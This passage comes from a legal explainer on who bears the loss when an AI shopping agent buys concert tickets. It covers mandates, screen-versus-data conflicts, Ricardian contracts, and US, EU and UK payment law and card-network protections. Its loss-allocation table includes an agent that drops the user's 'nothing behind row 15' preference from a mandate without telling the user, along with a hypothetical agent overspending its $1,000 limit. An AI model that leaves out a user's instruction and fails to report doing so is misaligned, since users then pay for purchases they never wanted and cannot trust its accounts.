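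The majority's method is also hard to apply to a language model. Nobody programmed the agent to choose row 22, and its developer probably doesn't know about this concert. The human decisions closest to that choice are the user's request and their approval of the limits.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contract. On this view, "near the main stage" might be too vague to bind the user, but a signed permission for two floor tickets at no more than $1,000 is much more definite. Such a mandate therefore limits the agent and also strengthens the seller's case. Scholz's argument may carry less weight in US states that have adopted section 14, which doesn't require detailed instructions.

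### One permission, four texts

By Friday, the terms of the concert purchase exist in several places:

| Text | What it contains | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | "No more than $1,000" | The user and the agent |
| Approval screen | "Up to $1,000 in total, including fees" | The user |
| Signed data | A maximum of 100000, in US dollars | The agent and the wallet |
| Seller's terms | "No refunds" | The seller and the agent |

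The Quoine case also involved a dispute over which text counted. The exchange's user agreement described a completed order as "irreversible". A separate risk statement on its website reserved the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". Quoine argued that this statement had become part of the agreement, which allowed changes without notice. The court held that none of the documents entitled Quoine to cancel the trades. A ticket seller could face a similar dispute if its cart and help pages contain different refund terms.

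Section 14 of the US act also allows an agent to accept terms that the user never reads, although other law determines what the terms mean and whether they are fair. Under section 8, a company can't enforce an electronic record against someone if the company prevented that person from saving or printing it. An agent should therefore save the seller's terms with the cart, so that everyone can later see which version the agent accepted.

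### When the screen and the signed data disagree

AP2 has no standard limit on the price of a single ticket, but a company could define one. Suppose a company does, and its approval screen reads "up to $1,000 in total", while the signed data permits up to $1,000 for each ticket and sets no total. If the agent buys two tickets at $900 each, the $1,800 purchase passes every check, even though the user expected to spend at most $1,000.

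In a dispute between the user and the company that produced the screen, the screen should prevail over the data, because the user could read the screen and the company was responsible for making the data match it. Courts also commonly interpret unclear consumer terms against the business that wrote them. The user's signature doesn't change this, because under the US act a person signs an electronic record by intending to adopt it, and the effect depends on the circumstances. Someone who approved a screen showing "$1,000 in total" gave little sign of agreeing to $1,800.

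If the seller received only the data, however, it had a valid mandate and no reason to suspect a problem, so it has a good case for keeping the $1,800. It would then be fairest for the company responsible for the screen to compensate the user for the extra $800.

That changes if the seller knew, or must have known, about the mistake. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers accidentally offered hare skins at a price per pound instead of per piece, which made them about two-thirds cheaper. The earlier negotiations and trade custom had both used prices per piece. The court held that the buyer couldn't reasonably have believed the offer was intended, so he couldn't enforce it. Similarly, a seller that had seen the words "$1,000 in total" could hardly claim to have relied on the limit per ticket.

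Sending the screen text to every seller would reveal the user's budget. The wallet already receives the spending limit, so it is a better place to check the text. The wallet could generate the approved wording from the data with a fixed template and refuse the payment if the result differed from what the user saw.

For businesses, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner's draft makes each party responsible for matching its system's settings to the contract. A company that entered a per-ticket limit when the contract set a limit on total spending would be in breach, even if its software followed the setting.

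### Ricardian contracts

A Ricardian contract puts the legal text and the machine-readable terms in one signed document. Ian Grigg, a financial cryptographer, developed the idea in the 1990s for a payment system called Ricardo. A bond issuer, for example, would write a contract people could read, mark the values software needed, and sign the whole file. Every later transaction would include the file's hash to identify the contract.

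A concert mandate could work the same way. The file would contain the sentence "The agent may spend no more than $1,000 in total, including fees" and a field that sets the total to 100000 US cents. The payment would include a hash of the whole file.

The hash wouldn't show whether the sentence and the field agree. A document with "$1,000 in total" in its text and a per-ticket limit in its data still has a valid hash. A Ricardian contract makes such a conflict easier to find and prove, because both versions are in the same signed file, but someone still has to compare them.

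### Should the code govern?

One solution is to agree that the code always prevails. Every party could then test a purchase in advance and get the same answer, without guessing how a court might interpret a sentence. A seller could rely on the data it received even if it had never seen the user's screen. This is reasonable for two trading companies that can inspect the code and negotiate over the risk.

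For consumers, it would turn programming errors, such as a confusion of cents with dollars, into agreed terms.

Even experts may reject the result when the code is wrong. The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016, published terms that gave its code priority over any explanation of the code. An attacker used a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. Most of the Ethereum community adopted a change to the blockchain that let investors recover their money, but a minority refused and continued the original version.

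UNCITRAL's model law doesn't give code priority. Article 6 allows a contract to consist of computer code, but the accompanying guide notes that code often only carries out terms that people have written elsewhere. It leaves the interpretation of those terms to existing law.

For consumer purchases, it makes sense for the code to decide whether a payment goes through on Friday, because nobody has time to interpret a paragraph while the tickets are selling out. In a later dispute over who owes whom money, the text that the user approved should carry more weight.

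### What a court needs to read a mandate

A judge can hire an expert to decode a mandate, but an expert can't recover information that nobody recorded. The mandate, or a document whose hash it contains, should include the following:

| Item | Concert example | Dispute it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | "Total" means tickets, fees and taxes; "floor" means the sections on an attached list | Whether a $35 fee counts |
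| Units | 100000 US cents for the whole order | $1,000 or $100,000, per order or per ticket |
| Version | The versions of the mandate format, screen template and seller's terms | Whether a later definition applies |
| Displayed text | The exact words and language the user saw | What the user approved |
| Rule of precedence | Which text applies if two of them conflict | Whether the screen or the data prevails |

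The record also has to remain readable. Under Section 12 of the US act, an electronic record satisfies a legal requirement to keep a document if it stays accurate and accessible. The section's comments warn that a company may replace its technology more than once in five to ten years. A company should therefore keep the definitions and the screen template along with the signed data.

A rule of precedence for the concert could read:

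> The agent may buy only what both this text and the signed data permit. If the two conflict and the agent has already made a purchase, this text applies between the user and the company that displayed it. A seller that did not see this text, and had no reason to suspect a conflict, may rely on the signed data.

The user can't bind the seller or the wallet provider to this rule just by signing. They would have to accept it too, perhaps through the rules of the payment network they already use.

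## Who bears the loss when an authorized payment was not wanted?

Payment law sorts disputed payments into two groups. If someone takes money from an account without the owner's permission, the payment is unauthorized, and the bank usually has to refund most or all of it. If the owner permitted the payment and regrets it, the bank generally owes nothing, and the owner has to ask the seller for a refund. (Whether the sale itself is binding is a separate matter. A seller with a valid contract can still demand the price after a bank refunds the payment.)

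An agent's purchase can be hard to place in either group, because the user did permit something. Take three versions of the concert purchase:

- **Over the limit:** The user signed a limit of $1,000, but the wallet didn't check it and the agent paid $1,200.
- **Behind a pillar:** The agent paid $900 for two floor seats, as the mandate permits, but a pillar blocks the view.
- **False text:** A seller's page falsely described row 22 as having the best view in the venue, so the agent bought two seats there for $900, which the mandate also permits.

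### Debit cards in the United States

Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. However, transfers by someone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account.

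Under the CFPB's official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker access is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. If the same rule applies to agents, the concert-goer bears the whole $1,200, not just the extra $200. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, warns that this rule may make consumers liable for their agents' mistakes.

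The rule may not apply. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human or an organization, so the software can't be one, though the company that runs it can. If the agent is only the user's tool, then the user initiated the transfer, and it still isn't unauthorized. The user's best argument is probably that they never furnished the agent with an access device for this payment. Someone who types a debit card number into an agent has clearly furnished one, but under AP2 the user signs limits and the wallet releases a token for one purchase, so the user could argue that they never gave the agent the means to pay $1,200. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November.

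Regulation E also makes banks correct certain errors, including an "incorrect" transfer. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly underwrite agents' mistakes. The bank seems unlikely to bear the loss for the seats behind the pillar, because it sent exactly the amount it was told to send.

The case of the false text is harder to decide. Under the fraud comment, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who initiated it obtained the access device through fraud. If a fake shop tricks the agent into revealing a card number and then makes further charges, the user has a strong claim. The seller in row 22 only took the payment the agent offered, so the comment fits that case poorly.

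The exception also affects cancellation. It ends when the user notifies the bank, and pressing "cancel" in the agent's app doesn't necessarily do that.

### Credit cards in the United States

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. But under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Because apparent authority is enough, a cardholder can lose the protection without having agreed to the charge. In an appeal about a company's American Express card, Judge Rogers (2004) held that the company had created apparent authority by repeatedly paying bills that listed an employee's charges. A user who pays several monthly bills listing an AI agent's purchases could face the same argument.

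The official comments on credit cards also make the cardholder liable when someone they gave the card to exceeds the authority they were given. So the user could have to pay for the over-the-limit purchase here too.

Credit cards offer more help to a user whose agent bought a seat behind a pillar. Section 12(c) of Regulation Z lets cardholders raise some complaints about a seller against the card issuer and withhold what they still owe on the purchase. They must first try to resolve the problem with the seller. The price generally must exceed $50, and the purchase must have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. The user has a good complaint if the listing promised a clear view, but not if the agent ignored a "restricted view" warning.

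### Europe: an exact amount and payee

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their payment provider. The provider normally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. PSD2 has no equivalent of the American comment about relatives and co-workers, so the user whose software paid more than the limit has a better claim to a refund than under American law, at least if the provider had accepted the limit as part of the user's consent. The provider might argue that the user was grossly negligent in letting software pay, which would shift the loss back to the user. That argument is weaker if the user never shared a password or card number.

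PSD2 fits open mandates badly because it requires strong customer authentication. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that EU and UK providers must apply this authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment. The user has to prove their identity with two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), or something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it.

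Suppose a European user signs a limit of €1,000. On Monday they provide a fingerprint, but nobody yet knows the price or which of the three sellers will have tickets. On Friday the agent signs for exactly €940 to one seller, but the user is in a meeting and provides nothing. The existing rules offer several partial solutions:

| Solution | Problem for the concert-goer |
|---|---|
| The user authenticates in advance with a seller, which later charges the card itself | The agent starts this purchase, not the seller, and the user would have to set this up with all three |
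| The user adds the sellers to a list of trusted payees at the bank | Banks don't have to offer such lists, and the list doesn't contain the €1,000 limit |
| The provider skips authentication because the payment looks low-risk | This exemption stops at €500 |
| The bank asks the user to authenticate on Friday | The seats may sell out first |

PSD2 does give users a right to a refund for some authorized payments. It applies to payments made through the seller, such as card payments, if the user didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. The user has eight weeks to claim. An open mandate doesn't set an exact amount, but a user who agreed to spend up to €1,000 can hardly call €900 unexpected. The right also covers only the price, so it wouldn't help with a pillar.

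### The EU's new regulation

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so PSD2 will govern agents' purchases until at least late 2028.

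Under the agreed text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, a record of strong customer authentication should not necessarily be enough on its own to prove that the user authorized a payment. If a user denies authorizing a payment, the provider must invite them to submit evidence before concluding that the user was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A mandate signed with a fingerprint would therefore be evidence, but a bank couldn't reject the user's claim on that basis alone.

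The other idea is that courts should consider whether a person authorized a payment on "manipulated premises" when they decide whether it was authorized. This could help a user who signed an $80 limit because a merchant's text had distorted the approval screen. It helps less in row 22, where the user approved accurate terms on Monday and the seller misled only the agent on Friday.

The regulation also creates a right to a refund when a fraudster impersonates the user's own bank or payment provider, but not when a shop lies about its goods. The text rejects a refund right for all fraud because it would be very expensive for providers and might make customers less careful.

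The company behind the approval screen could become liable too. According to The Fine Print (2026), a lawyer's blog, firms that support payment services without holding the money will have to cover direct losses, up to the value of each payment, if they fail to support strong customer authentication. An agent provider that supplies its own trusted surface might be one of these firms.

### Britain's rules and its 2026 review

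The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 implemented PSD2, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU, so the three purchases would have much the same outcomes there as in the EU. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 gives British credit card users additional protection by making the card issuer liable, along with the seller, for a breach of contract or a misrepresentation on items priced above £100 and up to £30,000. This could cover the false text if a court accepts that lying to the agent amounts to lying to the user. A claim can also fail if there is an extra company between the card and the seller.

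British regulators have said more about agents than the CFPB has. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (Payment Expert, 2026). In July, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, acknowledged that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026), and the government does not appear to have announced its decision yet.

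One proposal in the consultation would bring the law closer to an open mandate. A payment company could give the user's bank a mandate covering a series of future payments, and the bank would have to accept it. The bank would then have the user's permission on file before the agent tried to pay, but it still wouldn't know where the seats were.

### What card companies have promised

The major card networks go further than US law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, they have voluntarily removed cardholders' liability for unauthorized payments and added chargeback rights. A chargeback reverses a card payment through the banks, for example because the goods never arrived or didn't match their description. Merchant fees help pay for these protections. The pillar would be a reasonable ground for a chargeback if the listing had promised a clear view, but otherwise the buyer's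 complaint is about the agent's choice rather than the seller.

The association also warns that agents may choose cheaper ways to pay, such as digital currencies, that lack these protections. A user can prevent this with AP2's constraint on allowed payment instruments.

AP2 leaves it to the payment networks to decide who bears the loss. Mastercard's Fourez says Verifiable Intent will help resolve disputes "quickly and fairly", but doesn't promise a refund when an agent makes a mistake.

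American Express does make such a promise, for eligible US cards. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set these conditions:

1. The agent's provider has registered it with American Express and connected it through the company's developer kit.
2. The agent has sent American Express the purchase intent that the cardholder approved.
3. The purchase deviates from that intent.
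4. The cardholder has first tried to return the purchase, where that is possible.

The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the cardholder incurred directly. An executive gave Digital Commerce 360 (2026) the example of a customer who asks for green shoes and gets non-refundable red ones. That case is easy to judge because the colour is on record. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the harder example of a "quiet hotel room" that turns out to be next to a busy street. Under American Express's later framework, claims may fail if the wording is subjective, so a claim about "quiet" might not succeed.

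The $1,200 purchase would be a clear deviation. Row 22 would not, because it satisfies "floor seats" whether or not the seller lied. A seat behind a pillar would be a deviation only if the approved intent mentioned a clear view. So a wish that no verifier can test could still decide a claim, if the card issuer received those words.

Agent providers' contracts are less reassuring. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the British law firm Ashfords, warns that each company in the chain may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, so that every contract leaves the loss to someone else. McDougall's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that 58% of the British online merchants surveyed believed that agents had already bought from them, but only 41% felt very confident about the rules on liability.

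### Who should pay?

A loss should generally fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent such losses. But that party may be unable to absorb the loss.

Users can set clear limits and read the approval screen, and might do neither if someone else always covered the loss. But they can't inspect the model or see which seats it rejected, and $900 is a large loss for one person. Ashfords argues that if users bore the risk of every technically permitted payment, few would trust agents.

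**The agent's provider** controls how the agent drafts mandates and chooses products, so it can prevent the most errors. But making it pay for every unwelcome result would invite claims from people who simply changed their minds, and Ashfords warns that such liability could make useful services uneconomic. A provider's errors are also hard to insure because they can happen all at once. A faulty model update could buy the wrong seats for thousands of users in one morning, and a small company might not survive the claims.

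**The merchant** can easily describe its goods accurately, and a dishonest one shouldn't profit from misleading an agent. But an honest merchant can't know that a user hates sitting behind row 15. If merchants had to pay for unwanted purchases like that, many would block agents or make every user come back to confirm.

**The bank or card issuer** usually can't tell a good seat from a bad one, but it can spread losses over millions of purchases. Suppose 1 agent order in 200 ended in a total loss. At Forter's average agent order of $218, covering those losses would cost about $1.09 per order. The concert-goer would pay $4.50 instead of facing a 0.5% risk of losing $900. But if banks absorbed the cost, agent providers would have little financial reason to improve.

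The best arrangement is probably to have the card issuer refund clear deviations first and then recover the money from whoever caused them. The new EU regulation works this way for some frauds. The payer's provider refunds the user, and can then claim compensation from, for example, an online platform that ignored reports of fraudulent content. Applied to the concert tickets, the final loss would fall as follows:

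| What went wrong | Who should finally pay |
|---|---|
| The wallet accepted $1,200 under a $1,000 limit | The wallet provider |
| The agent left "nothing behind row 15" out of the mandate without telling the user | The agent's provider |
| The seller hid the pillar or lied about row 22 | The seller, or the bank that handles its card payments if the seller has disappeared |
| The user approved "any floor seat, even at the back" and later regretted it | The user |

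Some losses don't fit any row. For example, the seller might not have known about the pillar and so left it out of the listing, and the agent might not have checked a seating plan. The provider was arguably better placed to prevent the loss because it could have made the agent check, but a cautious user could also have asked for a clear view. Splitting the loss between them, perhaps with the user paying the first $50, would give both a reason to be careful.

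Assigning the loss depends on finding out what happened. Ashfords proposes that providers keep the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, any warning signs, and why the agent did or didn't ask for confirmation. AP2's mandates contain only part of that, and the agent's provider holds most of the rest. A rule that presumed the provider responsible whenever those logs were missing would give it a strong reason to keep them.
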